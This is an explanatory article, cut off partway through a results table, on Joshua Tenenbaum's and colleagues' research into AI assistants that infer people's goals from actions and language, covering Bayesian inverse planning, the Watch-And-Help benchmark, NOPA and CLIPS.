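# Joshua Tenenbaum's work on AI assistants that infer human goals from actions and language

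## The assistance problem and inverse planning, 2009 to 2020

Goal inference means estimating what someone is trying to achieve from what they do or say. It matters for AI assistants because people rarely spell out their goals. Someone who fills a kettle and takes down two cups probably wants tea for two, and a good helper would fetch the milk without being asked. An AI assistant likewise has to infer the goal and start acting before the evidence is complete. Researchers in this field call the person who has the goal the principal.

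Joshua Tenenbaum, a professor of computational cognitive science at MIT, has worked on the assistance problem for well over a decade. The MIT Siegel Family Quest for Intelligence's profile *Joshua Tenenbaum* describes his interest as "reverse engineering human intelligence". Other researchers led most of this work, with Tenenbaum as a senior coauthor. Chris Baker and Tomer Ullman were first authors of the two 2009 papers below, and Tan Zhi-Xuan was first author of the 2020 one. Tenenbaum and Vikash Mansinghka, also at MIT, advised Zhi-Xuan's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, which includes CLIPS, a system that combines a person's actions with ambiguous instructions. Tenenbaum also coauthored Watch-And-Help (2021), in which an assistant infers a household goal by watching someone act.

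Tenenbaum has put his name to a broader aim than household help. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, a perspective article with Tenenbaum among its senior authors, Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) want machines that are "not just tools for thought, but partners in thought". One of their requirements is that such a partner understand the person it works with. The article came out after most of the systems described here, so it is better read as a statement of where the work had arrived than as its original plan. The British Academy's *Dr Joshua Tenenbaum FBA*, published on his election as an international fellow in 2026, describes a similar aim of making AI more "understandable, safe and pro-human".

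### Inverse planning

Inverse planning reverses the usual process of going from a goal to actions. It infers the goal from observed actions by finding which goal would make them a sensible plan. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) turned this idea into a calculation in *Action understanding as inverse planning* and tested it against human judgment.

The calculation starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible goal before the person has moved. For each goal, a planner then works out the cost of every available action, which is the cost of the step itself plus that of the remaining route. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues used, a straight step costs 1, a diagonal step √2 and standing still 1, and the costs stop once the agent reaches its goal.

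People do not always take the cheapest route, so the model needs some tolerance for error. A Boltzmann policy supplies it by turning costs into probabilities:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the action under that goal)

The rationality parameter β sets how strict the model is. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and at high values the agent almost always picks the cheapest one. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each goal once the evidence is in:

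P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

In an invented example, a person has one of two goals, A or B, each with a prior of 0.5, and β is 1. Stepping left leads to a total cost of 4 if the goal is A and 6 if it is B, and stepping right reverses these costs. Someone who wants A therefore steps left with probability e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶), which is 0.88, and someone who wants B does so with probability 0.12. After one step left, the posterior for A is 0.88. After a second step left with the same cost gap, it rises to 0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²), which is 0.98.

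Only the gap between the costs matters here, so 40 and 42 would give the same answer as 4 and 6. The answer also depends heavily on β, since a single step would raise the probability of A to 0.98 at β = 2 but only to 0.73 at β = 0.5. The updating works one action at a time, which an assistant needs in order to revise its guess during the task. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) write it as a running weight for each goal, which they multiply by the probability of each new action and then rescale.

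To test whether people reason in roughly this way, Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants short animations of a dot, described as an alien, moving through a maze towards one of three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. A version of the model in which the alien can change goals correlated with the average ratings at r = 0.97. The correlation was 0.82 for a version with one fixed goal, because it could only treat a change of direction as noise.

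Those figures look less impressive next to the 0.96 reached by a crude rule included for comparison, which assumes the goal is whatever the agent has just moved towards. The rule gives the same answer as the changing-goal model on most paths, but the two differ where the latest step is ambiguous and the earlier path is not. In some mazes, a gap in the wall offered a short cut to goal B. When the alien walked around the wall instead, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, apparently reasoning that an alien bound for B would have used the gap. The changing-goal model reproduced this judgement, but the crude rule did not. A second experiment, with 16 participants, asked what the alien's goal had been at an earlier moment. The changing-goal model reached 0.95, the crude rule 0.91 and the fixed-goal model 0.57.

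In 2009, the evidence for inverse planning came from a fairly small set of informative trials in very simple worlds. The experiments tested the model as an account of human psychology, by measuring its agreement with human observers, and nobody had yet used it to help anyone.

### Helping as a goal

The second 2009 paper, *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009), models how people recognize at a glance that one agent is helping another, even though helping can take forms as different as pushing someone along, clearing an obstacle or just getting out of the way. It defines the first agent's reward as the reward that agent expects the other to get, multiplied by a weight, minus the cost of its own actions. The weight is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer. An observer can then apply inverse planning to both agents together, without knowing in advance what either of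 them wants.

Ullman and colleagues showed twenty adults 96 clips of a large and a small agent in a maze containing a flower, a tree and sometimes a boulder, and asked them to judge each agent's goal. The inverse planning model's correlation with their judgments of the large agent was r = 0.86 for helping and 0.81 for hindering. A rival model based on ten visual cues, such as distances and changes in distance, reached 0.67 and 0.66. The cue model did slightly better on simple object goals (0.85 and 0.90, against 0.79 and 0.77), so the advantage of inverse planning was in distinguishing helping from hindering. When the researchers fitted the cue model to scenes without a boulder and tested it on scenes with one, its correlation fell to 0.42.

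People and the model disagreed about one scene in a way that matters for assistants. The large agent nudged the small one a single step closer to a flower that the small one had almost reached. People took this as strong evidence of helping. The model did not, because the small agent would have reached the flower anyway and the nudge took effort. Ullman and colleagues also noted that people often help with goals they think will probably fail, which the researchers' definition of helping does not cover.

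### Goals behind mistaken plans

Both 2009 models assume that the agent can work out the best plan but occasionally makes mistakes in carrying it out. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) acknowledges this limit in its Boltzmann policy, which can account for unsystematic errors but not other forms of approximate rationality. The model fits someone who occasionally takes a wrong turn, but not someone who never looks more than a few moves ahead.

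*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) addresses how to infer people's goals when they plan badly. Its main test is a maze puzzle with locked doors, single-use keys and three coloured gems. In one case, the agent wants the blue gem but uses its first key on the nearest door instead of collecting two more keys first, which puts the gem permanently out of reach. A method that assumes people only pursue goals they can still achieve would have to rule out the blue gem. An assistant using that method would therefore miss the person's goal when they most needed help.

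In Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), a person's mistakes come from limited planning. The modelled person searches ahead until a randomly drawn budget of effort runs out, then follows the most promising partial plan found. They plan again when that plan ends or something unexpected happens. Medium budgets are the most common, and very large ones are rare.

The observer in SIPS keeps a set of weighted guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. When a new observation arrives, the algorithm extends only the plans that have run out and gives more weight to the guesses that fit the observation. It can discard weak guesses and later bring back a discarded goal. Each guess needs only a little planning at a time, so the algorithm can run online without first solving the whole problem for every goal.

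In a pilot study, eight people judged the agent's goal on ten paths, six of them inefficient or failed. SIPS correlated with their average judgments at r = 0.89, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with a Boltzmann policy. The two methods differed clearly when an agent turned back to fetch a key it had passed. People's judgments and SIPS's estimates of the goal both changed, while the Boltzmann method's estimates stayed the same, because its action noise makes undoing a step fairly likely whatever the goal. Eight people is a small sample, though, and the researchers chose the paths to display mistakes.

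They also measured accuracy on four kinds of task. The table gives the share of cases in which the true goal ranked first after three quarters of the path, with the average computing time per step in brackets. The "oracle" version of the comparison method had the full paths in advance, which no real assistant could have.

| Task | Possible goals | SIPS | Comparison method | Oracle version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
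| Taxi | 3 | 0.67 (2.55 s) | 0.92 (0.16 s) | 0.86 (0.12 s) |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 0.74 (0.86 s) | 0.33 (154 s) | 0.80 (7.01 s) |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 0.91 (4.15 s) | 0.56 (63.6 s) | 0.96 (2.12 s) |
| Detecting network intrusions | 20 | 0.87 (28.0 s) | 0.05 (1,069 s) | 1.00 (6.00 s) |

The ordinary comparison method won on the tiny taxi problem. On the gem and intrusion tasks it did no better than chance, because its planner had not converged. Much of the gain from SIPS is therefore computational. The oracle version was more accurate than SIPS on all four tasks at this late stage, but a quarter of the way through the gem puzzle, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 74% of cases, against 44% for the oracle. The early figure probably matters more for an assistant, because there is still time to help.

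Another limitation is that the inefficient paths in these tests came from the same planning model that SIPS assumes. On paths from five human volunteers, SIPS's accuracy was 0.79 on the gem puzzle and 0.73 on the block words, which is reassuring, though the sample was small. Accuracy fell to 0.43 in the worst mismatch that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tried, in which the agent measured its progress on the block words much more crudely than SIPS assumed.

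SIPS also needs a finite list of goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) addresses open-ended goals. It returns to a Boltzmann policy over actions but still assumes that people plan with limited computation. SIPS has also become faster. Zhi-Xuan reports in the thesis that it runs faster than real time and scales to hundreds of possible goals.

### The assistance game

SIPS only observes, whereas an assistant that joins in changes the situation it is observing, and a principal who knows the assistant is learning may behave differently. The standard formal account of this came from outside Tenenbaum's group. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the human's objective. The human knows the objective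 from the start, while the robot has only a prior over what it might be. Both see the state of the world and each other's actions.

The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so nobody has to program either behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. The human first makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Acting alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that sees two paperclips will infer that the human prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. Making one of each is worth only 1.00, but it shows the robot that the human values the two almost equally, and the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. The best move for a human with a helper therefore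 differs from the best move for a human alone, which the models of Baker and colleagues do not allow for.

Such games are hard to solve exactly. In general, cooperative problems in which each player has private information take known algorithms doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an assistance game reduces to an easier problem, planning for a single decision-maker who cannot see part of the state (a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP). But at every step, this decision-maker must choose both a robot action and a complete rule specifying the human's action for each possible goal. The number of possible rules is the number of human actions raised to the power of the number of goals.

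Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a kitchen example to show how the problem grows with the number of possible recipes. A human and a robot can each prepare one of three ingredients or do nothing, so each has four actions. With two possible recipes, there are 4² × 4 = 64 combinations to consider at each step, and with ten there are more than four million. The running time of exact POMDP algorithms is exponential in the number of combinations.

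Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid this explosion. The human knows the goal, so once the robot's planned responses are fixed, the planner can calculate the human's best action directly instead of searching over rules. The planner then has to search only the robot's four actions, which made exact methods faster by several orders of magnitude. Their method also allows for a human who follows a Boltzmann policy instead of acting perfectly. The problem is still a POMDP, though, and the planner must evaluate every action against every belief the robot might come to hold, so exact methods can solve only small problems.

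In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, the paper that introduced CLIPS, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) give a second reason for not insisting on exact solutions, which is that such solutions may assume people have more strategic skill than they do. They instead fix a model of how the human plans and acts, which inverse planning can supply, and look for an approximately good response to it. This makes the problem manageable, but the assistant then plans around one assumed kind of person. If that assumption is wrong, the assistant may infer the wrong goal and help with that instead.

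## Watch-And-Help and its online version, 2020 to 2023

An assistant that acts on a wrong guess about a person's goal can leave that person worse off than if they had no assistant. Puig, Shu and colleagues (2020) built a simulated household where they could measure this harm, and described it in *Watch-And-Help*. Xavier Puig was the first of the paper's eight authors, who included Tenenbaum. ICLR, a machine learning conference, published the paper in 2021.

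Watch-And-Help is a challenge for AI researchers, a set of tasks with a common way of scoring, in which an assistant called Bob helps a simulated person called Alice with housework. In the Watch stage, Bob sees one recording of Alice doing a task alone. In the Help stage, Bob joins Alice in a different apartment, with the objects in new places, and the two have to reach the same goal as quickly as possible. The plates may now be in another room, so Bob can't just copy Alice's movements and has to work out what she was trying to achieve.

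A goal is a list of predicates, each with a count. For instance, "ON(plate, dinnertable):2; ON(wineglass, dinnertable):1" means two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table, and any plates will do. This format allows for individual taste, since one person may set out wine glasses and another water glasses. Each goal has two to eight predicates, which Puig and colleagues drew from 30 types covering five activities: setting the dinner table, putting groceries in the fridge, preparing a simple meal, washing dishes, and reading a book with snacks or drinks.

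Watch-And-Help has 1,011 training tasks and two test sets of 100 tasks each. Each goal in the first test set belongs to a single activity, as in training, but combines predicates in a way that no training goal does. Goals in the second set mix two activities, such as putting away groceries and washing dishes. The Help stage of the test tasks takes place in two apartments that never appear in training. An attempt fails if the goal is incomplete after 250 steps.

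### The simulated person

The tasks run in VirtualHome-Social, an extension of the VirtualHome simulator that lets several agents act at the same time. In *VirtualHome*, the doctoral thesis that brings this work together, Puig Fernández (2023) explains that simulation lets researchers develop assistants safely and at scale before putting them into the real world.

Alice is a planning program that can see only objects that are in the same room and outside closed containers. She keeps probabilities for where everything else might be and updates them as she searches. At every step, she takes one arrangement of the home that fits those probabilities and plans for it at two levels. Monte Carlo tree search picks the next subgoal, such as getting a particular plate onto the table, by trying many possible sequences of subgoals and concentrating on the promising ones. A second planner then works backwards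 from the subgoal until it finds an action that Alice can take immediately. Because the search is limited, her plans are reasonable but not the best possible.

Puig and colleagues tested whether Alice behaves like a person by showing eight people videos of household tasks in which either Alice or a human player controlled the character. The viewers rated how human the behaviour looked on a five-point scale, giving Alice an average of 3.38 and the human players 3.72. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a modest one. Some viewers noticed that Alice occasionally searched the rooms in an odd order.

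### How Bob infers the goal

Bob infers goals with a neural network trained on recordings paired with their true goals. At each step of a recording, a Transformer (a network that relates the items in its input to one another) encodes the objects in view. An LSTM, which carries information forward through a sequence, then links the steps. The network averages the result over the whole recording and passes it to 30 classifiers, one for each type of predicate. Each classifier estimates how many times its predicate appears in the goal.

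The network is a classifier that learns from examples which patterns of household states go with which goals. It does not do inverse planning, because it never works out what Alice would do if she had a particular goal. Bob receives a single inferred goal before the Help stage begins, with no alternatives and no way to revise it.

The table shows how well the network recovered the predicates. Precision is the share of inferred predicates that were in the goal, and recall is the share of the goal's predicates that the network inferred.

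| Test tasks | Input to the network | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One activity | Household states throughout the recording | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| One activity | Final state only | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| One activity | Alice's actions | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One activity | None (chance level) | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Two activities | Household states throughout the recording | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The result for the final state suggests that the Watch stage is fairly easy, because Alice always completes the task in the recording and much of the answer is visible at the end. An assistant in a real home would seldom have that advantage, because the task would still be under way. The drop on mixed activities is more worrying, because every predicate in those goals also appears in training. Puig and colleagues conclude that the network had overfitted to the combinations it had seen, so it had partly learned which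 predicates usually go together. Such a classifier can misjudge the goals of someone who washes up while putting away the shopping, even though each action is easy to interpret on its own.

### How much Bob helps

Once Bob has a goal, a hierarchical planner like Alice's chooses a subgoal and then an action. Puig and colleagues compared this version of Bob with two that used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. One was a hybrid that learned to choose subgoals but left the actions to a planner, and it also helped effectively. The other learned to choose both subgoals and actions, and it did no better than random actions. It usually picked up the right object but then failed to put it in the right place.

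Planning worked best when Bob knew the true goal and could predict which subgoal Alice would pursue next, because the two could then divide the work. Otherwise, both might go for the same fork. Bob also sometimes blocked Alice's path, because the planner did not consider the exact routes either would take. If Bob took an apple from a cabinet, Alice might go back there to look for it.

On the mixed tasks, the best assistant produced a speedup of 0.21. At that rate, a task that takes Alice 100 steps alone would take about 83 with help. But the success rate fell from 95.4% for Alice alone to 88.6% with help, so the failure rate more than doubled. Puig and colleagues attribute the weaker performance on these tasks to errors in goal inference. The inference had a precision of 0.68, so about a third of the predicates that Bob tried to achieve were not part of Alice's goal.

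The review *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) still treats Watch-And-Help as an important benchmark because it tests an agent's understanding through collaboration. But Bob can save Alice time without understanding her goal. Even a Bob that acts at random sometimes opens a cupboard and reveals the object she is looking for. The speedup therefore needs to be read alongside the accuracy of the goal inference.

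### Help towards a wrong goal

Puig and colleagues also gave the planning version of Bob a random goal, to see what a capable assistant does when it is badly wrong about Alice's goal. It often undid what Alice had achieved. Conflicts arose in 40% of all episodes, and in 65% of those involving groceries or meals. Those two activities are probably the worst affected because all seven items that go into the fridge when putting away groceries go onto the dinner table when preparing a meal.

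Better planning does not make up for poor goal inference, and can make its consequences worse. A Bob that took random actions made no significant difference to Alice's performance, presumably because it rarely finished anything, but the planner could find the objects, carry them away and put them where Alice did not want them.

The researchers then replaced the simulated Alice with real people. Six people first did 30 of the test tasks alone as a baseline. In the main experiment, 12 people completed 90 trials on the same 30 tasks, each trial with one of three assistants: the planner with an inferred goal, the hybrid, or the planner with a random goal. The participants knew exactly what their goal was. Afterwards, they rated how well the assistant had understood the goal, how helpful it had been and whether they would trust it. The three assistants ranked in the same order as with the simulated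 Alice, and the ratings agreed with the measured performance.

The main difference was that people coped better with a mistaken assistant. In one task, the goal included a wine glass on the dinner table, but Bob was trying to put it in the dishwasher. The simulated Alice got stuck in a loop with Bob, moving the glass back and forth. A human player put everything else on the table first and came back to the glass at the end. That completed the task because an episode stops as soon as every predicate in the goal is true, whereas in a real kitchen Bob could have taken the glass away again.

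This result means that tests with the simulated Alice somewhat overstate the harm of bad help, but the human player still had to notice Bob's error and plan around it. Bob learned nothing from the conflict. Puig and colleagues argued that an assistant should update its inference about the person's goal while helping, since a person who undoes its work is giving strong evidence that the inference is wrong.

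### Removing the demonstration

Online Watch-And-Help puts that proposal into practice. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it along with an assistant of the same name, short for Neurally-guided Online Probabilistic Assistance. Puig and Tianmin Shu contributed equally, and Tenenbaum and Antonio Torralba, Puig's doctoral adviser, were coauthors. The assistant starts work in the same home as the principal, without first watching a recording, and has to infer the goal from what the principal is doing.

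The five kinds of task are setting a table, loading a dishwasher, stocking a fridge, preparing a meal and getting snacks. They allow 661 different goals. The assistant does not know which kind of task is under way, and it may be unsure which objects the principal needs, how many, or where they should go. The online version is easier than the original in one respect, because both agents can see the state of the whole home. Its speedups are therefore not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

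NOPA combines a neural network with inverse planning because inverse planning alone is slow when there are hundreds of goals to check, while a network alone can propose goals that don't explain the principal's actions. The network compares the home's initial and current states and proposes 20 goals. It ignores the order of events in between because it trains on episodes in which the principal works alone, and an assistant's help would disrupt any sequence the network had learned.

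For each proposed goal, a planner predicts what the principal would do over the next 15 steps. NOPA discards a proposal if the principal takes an action that is not in the predicted plan. When no proposals are left, or the 15 steps are over, the network makes 20 new ones. NOPA uses the share of surviving proposals that contain a predicate as the probability that the principal needs it.

Discarding goals in this way is a blunter form of inverse planning than the Boltzmann policy, under which an unexpected action would make a goal less likely but would not rule it out. A principal who takes an unusual route could cause NOPA to discard the correct goal. The risk is lower because several proposals can share a goal but predict different ways of reaching it, and because a discarded goal can return in the next batch.

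### Choosing help under uncertainty

NOPA does not have to settle on one complete goal before helping. It looks for a subgoal that would be useful under many of the surviving proposals. For each possible subgoal *e*, it calculates a value:

V(e) = w_r × p(e) × max(L_M(e) − L_H(e), 0) − w_c × L_H(e) − w_m × [D(s₀, ŝ(e)) − D(s₀, s_t)]

The first term is the expected benefit, where p(e) is the probability that the principal needs the subgoal, L_M(e) is the number of steps the principal would take to reach it, and L_H(e) is the number the assistant would take. If the assistant would be slower, the benefit is zero. The second term subtracts the assistant's effort. The third penalizes disturbance to the home, where D measures the difference between two states, s₀ is the initial state, s_t is the current state, and ŝ(e) is the state after the assistant reaches the subgoal. Puig and colleagues set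 the three weights at 1, 1 and 5.

The third term becomes a bonus when the assistant puts something back where it came from. If NOPA has picked up a fork and then learns that the principal has enough forks, it can return the fork instead of leaving it somewhere else.

In one of the paper's examples, a principal has picked up two forks. NOPA infers that the principal also needs two plates but cannot tell whether the plates should go on the dining table or the coffee table, so it hands them to the principal. This works because the possible subgoals include intermediate states as well as final ones. Whichever table the principal has in mind, the principal will hold a plate at some point in the plan.

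Some invented numbers show how the formula leads to that choice. Suppose half the proposals put a plate on the dining table, which would take the principal 40 steps and the assistant 12. If the move adds one change to the home, its value is 0.5 × 28 − 12 − 5, or −3. Now suppose every proposal has the principal holding the plate at some point, which would take the principal 30 steps and the assistant 10. If handing it over also adds one change, its value is 20 − 10 − 5, or 5. If the principal then walks to the dining table and every proposal now puts the plate there, putting it there directly is worth 28 − 12 − 5, or 11, and becomes the better choice.

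NOPA can also wait, as it did at first in a task where the principal was setting a kitchen table for three. When the principal walked towards the dishwasher at step 2, NOPA rejected proposals involving apples and salmon, which were nearby but not inside the dishwasher. At step 8 the principal took a fork, and NOPA inferred that at least one place setting was needed and went to get a plate. Where to put the settings became clear at step 10, when the principal walked to the kitchen table. NOPA took longer to establish the number of settings, and it avoided fetching too many objects by raising its estimate gradually.

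### Tests of NOPA

Puig and colleagues tested NOPA on 100 tasks in two apartments that it had not seen in training. An oracle assistant that knew the true goal achieved a speedup of 1.29, which would cut a 100-step task to about 44 steps. NOPA outperformed every other assistant that did not know the goal, but the paper shows its speedup only in a bar chart.

The most informative baseline used the same network as NOPA but acted only on the most probable goal, much as Bob had in the original challenge. NOPA helped more, which supports considering several possible goals at once. Its advantage was larger when the network had trained on 300 episodes instead of 6,000 and proposed goals less accurately. Another baseline looked for subgoals that would be useful across randomly drawn goals, without trying to infer the principal's own goal. Its low speedup suggests that general helpfulness is not enough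 in a home with so many possible tasks.

The researchers also removed parts of NOPA to see what each contributed. Without inverse planning, the speedup fell significantly, because poor proposals stayed in the set and the inference took longer to become accurate. Replacing the network's proposals with random ones also made goal inference much worse. These two results are the paper's best evidence for combining learning with inverse planning. Removing the rule about returning objects changed the speed only slightly, but the assistant then made 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the home.

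Ten people then replaced the simulated principal in 40 trials on ten of the test tasks. In each trial, the person worked alone or with one of three assistants (NOPA, the single-goal rival or one with a random goal), without knowing which assistant it was. The ranking was the same as in simulation. NOPA's performance with people did not differ significantly from its performance in simulation (p = 0.40), but ten tasks are too few to establish that the two are equal.

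The human trials matter because the larger test gives NOPA an advantage. NOPA predicts the principal's actions with the same kind of planner that controls the simulated principal, and a real person may plan quite differently. Online Watch-And-Help remains useful for comparing other methods of goal inference. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses it with NOPA's helping planner to test language models. The principal in these tasks never speaks. When NOPA cannot tell which table the plates are for, it has to watch for another clue or hand them over, though a few words from the principal could tell it where they go.

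## CLIPS: combining actions with ambiguous instructions, 2023 to 2024

"Can you pass me the red key?" is ambiguous if there are three red keys. A listener who has watched the speaker walk towards a particular door can often tell which key they mean, because only one of the three would be useful there. The request also helps the listener interpret the walk, which on its own might fit several goals.

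CLIPS, short for Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Plan Search, infers a person's goals from both actions and language. Tan Zhi-Xuan and Lance Ying, who contributed equally, developed it with Vikash Mansinghka and Tenenbaum. It grew out of a 2023 model by the same four researchers that inferred goals from actions and speech but did not provide assistance.

### Inferring a team's goal

For the 2023 model, Ying and colleagues turned the maze puzzle from the SIPS work into a two-player game called multi-agent Doors, Keys & Gems. A human principal wants one of four coloured gems, and a robot assistant can fetch keys and unlock doors but cannot pick up gems. Keys are single-use, as before, and open only doors of their own colour. The players can pass items to each other when on adjacent squares. The penalty for waiting is 60% of the penalty for any other action, so a player with nothing useful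 to do will stand still.

An outside observer hears the principal give one instruction, watches both players, and has to infer which gem the principal wants. A full model would be complicated, because the robot has beliefs about the principal's goal and the principal chooses words with those beliefs in mind. Ying and colleagues avoid this complexity by treating the team as a single mind with one goal and one joint plan, which assigns actions to both players. They acknowledge that this assumption is peculiar, since players who already share a plan have no reason to talk about it, but defend it as an approximation that takes little computation.

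In one of their scenarios, the principal can walk straight to the green gem, but a red door and a blue door block the way to the other three. At first, all four gems seem about equally likely. Once people hear "Can you unlock the blue door for me?", they favour the yellow and blue gems, which are closer to the blue door. A principal who wanted the green gem would not need help, and one who wanted the red gem would ask for the red door.

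Ying and colleagues tested the model on 20 scenarios with 120 participants, half of whom heard the instructions. The model's estimates had a correlation of 0.96 with that half's average judgments, compared with 0.87 for a version that ignored the instructions. The researchers chose the model's noise level to fit these judgments, but the correlation stayed high across a wide range of noise levels.

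Instructions helped participants most at the start, and for an assistant this timing matters more than the correlation. Before anyone had moved, participants gave the true goal a probability of 0.51 with an instruction and 0.23 without one. By the end, the figures were 0.94 and 0.92.

### From a plan to a sentence

In CLIPS, the assistant itself infers the person's goal and then acts on that inference. To interpret a request, it needs a model of how a person's goal leads to the words they say.

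The modelled principal has a goal from a fixed list and makes a joint plan for reaching it. The plan is a Boltzmann policy over both players' actions. CLIPS assigns probabilities to 33 values of the rationality parameter β, from 1/8 to 32, and updates these probabilities as the principal acts. This makes it less vulnerable to a bad choice of β than a model with a single value.

The principal then follows the plan and sometimes says a short part of it aloud. CLIPS models this by running the plan forward and keeping only the actions worth mentioning, such as handing over a key or unlocking a door. It turns a small selection of them, at most three in the maze game, into a formal command, such as "you hand me a key, and the key is red". A language model estimates how likely a person is to express that command in the words the assistant heard. Its prompt includes 18 examples of commands paired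 with sentences.

The language model has a narrow job here. It never sees the maze, and nobody asks it what the principal wants. It only scores the wording, and CLIPS adds up its scores over every command that the plan could produce. The result is the utterance likelihood, the probability that the principal would say the sentence if they had that plan in mind:

P(sentence | plan) = Σ P(sentence | command) × P(command | plan)

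Bayes' rule combines this with the evidence from the principal's actions:

P(goal, plan | evidence) ∝ P(goal, plan) × P(sentence | plan) × P(principal's actions | plan)

A request for a red key specifies the colour but not which key the principal means. It therefore raises the probability of every goal whose plan has the assistant handing over a red key. The principal's movements help narrow down those goals, and CLIPS uses the plans for the remaining ones to choose which key to fetch. The same method can fill in what a request leaves out. In one problem, the principal asks for a single red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS fetches both.

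The idea that people say something brief and useful comes from Rational Speech Act theory, in which speakers choose words by considering how listeners will interpret them, and listeners interpret those words by considering why the speaker chose them. CLIPS uses only part of this theory. It models the principal as picking at random among the actions worth mentioning. Ying and colleagues point out that a more thoughtful speaker would mention the actions that distinguish the plan from others the listener might expect. For example, if every goal requires a red key but only one also requires a blue key, a thoughtful speaker with that goal would ask for the blue key, whereas CLIPS treats the two requests as equally likely.

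This simplification keeps the calculation manageable, though some assistance games do not need it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games in which the two-way reasoning settles the goal in a single step, making an exact solution practical. The paper demonstrates it on a simple block-building task.

### Why the assistant ignores its own actions

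An outside observer can learn about the players' plan from both players' actions, because both are following it. An assistant chose its own actions without knowing the principal's goal, so it cannot learn about the goal from them in the same way.

Suppose the assistant has stood still for three steps because it was unsure what to do. If the principal can reach one of the gems alone, the joint plan for that gem also has the assistant standing still. If each idle step is twice as likely under that plan as under a rival one, counting all three would multiply by eight the odds that the principal wants that gem. The assistant would conclude that the principal doesn't need its help and keep standing still, although the principal had given no new evidence.

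CLIPS avoids this by treating the assistant's actions as interventions, which change the state of the maze but provide no evidence about the principal's goal. Ying and colleagues noted in 2023 that an assistant using their model would need this change. In the CLIPS paper, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that some earlier work on cooperative inference counted both players' actions as evidence even when the observer was one of the players.

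### Choosing the cheapest help

Like NOPA, CLIPS can act while several goals are still possible. For each available action, it estimates the total cost of reaching each possible goal and averages these costs, weighted by the goals' probabilities. It then takes the action with the lowest expected cost.

In an invented example, the assistant has watched the principal move and assigns a probability of 0.6 to the yellow gem being the goal and 0.4 to the blue gem. The principal then asks for the red key. This request has a likelihood of 0.20 if the goal is yellow and 0.05 if it is blue, so the probability of yellow rises to (0.6 × 0.20) / (0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05), or 0.86. The assistant can fetch key 2, which suits the yellow gem, or key 1, which suits the blue one. It can also take a safe option that works fairly well for both.

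| Option | Cost if yellow | Cost if blue | Expected cost before the request | Expected cost after the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch key 2 | 8 | 14 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| Fetch key 1 | 13 | 9 | 11.4 | 12.4 |
| Safe option | 9 | 9 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

Before the request, the safe option has the lowest expected cost, even though yellow is the more likely goal. After the request, fetching key 2 has a slightly lower expected cost. The choice depends on the costs as well as the probabilities, and here the assistant should fetch key 2 only if it is more than 83% sure of yellow. If the request had been three times as likely under yellow instead of four, the probability of yellow would have been 82%, and the safe option would still have been best.

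One test problem shows why this caution matters. The principal asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two. CLIPS assigns the blue gem a higher probability of being the principal's goal than the green one. The most efficient route to the blue gem is through door 2, but opening that door would put the green gem out of reach, so CLIPS unlocks door 3, which leads to both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared CLIPS with an assistant that picks one goal at random, weighted by the same probabilities, and follows the best plan for it. That assistant opened door 2 in 66% of attempts.

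### Tests of CLIPS

The researchers wrote 30 problems for the maze game and 25 for VirtualHome, the simulated household used in Watch-And-Help. In one household problem, the principal puts three plates on the table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?", and the assistant has to work out that it should bring three of each. Ten of the household problems include more than one instruction.

The researchers compared CLIPS with versions that used only language or only actions, and with a literal assistant that interpreted the instruction without considering the principal's goal or movements. In the maze game, they also tested GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, and asked 100 people to judge the same problems. Each person saw 15 of them, chose the gems the principal seemed likely to want, and said which keys the robot should fetch or which doors it should unlock.

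In the table, precision and recall refer to the forms of help each method chose. Plan length is relative to CLIPS, so 1.26 means 26% longer. The literal assistant in the maze game is the version that carried out the request in the most efficient way.

| Setting and method | Probability of true goal | Precision | Recall | Plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze: CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
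| Maze: language only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 |
| Maze: actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 |
| Maze: literal assistant | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 |
| Maze: GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – |
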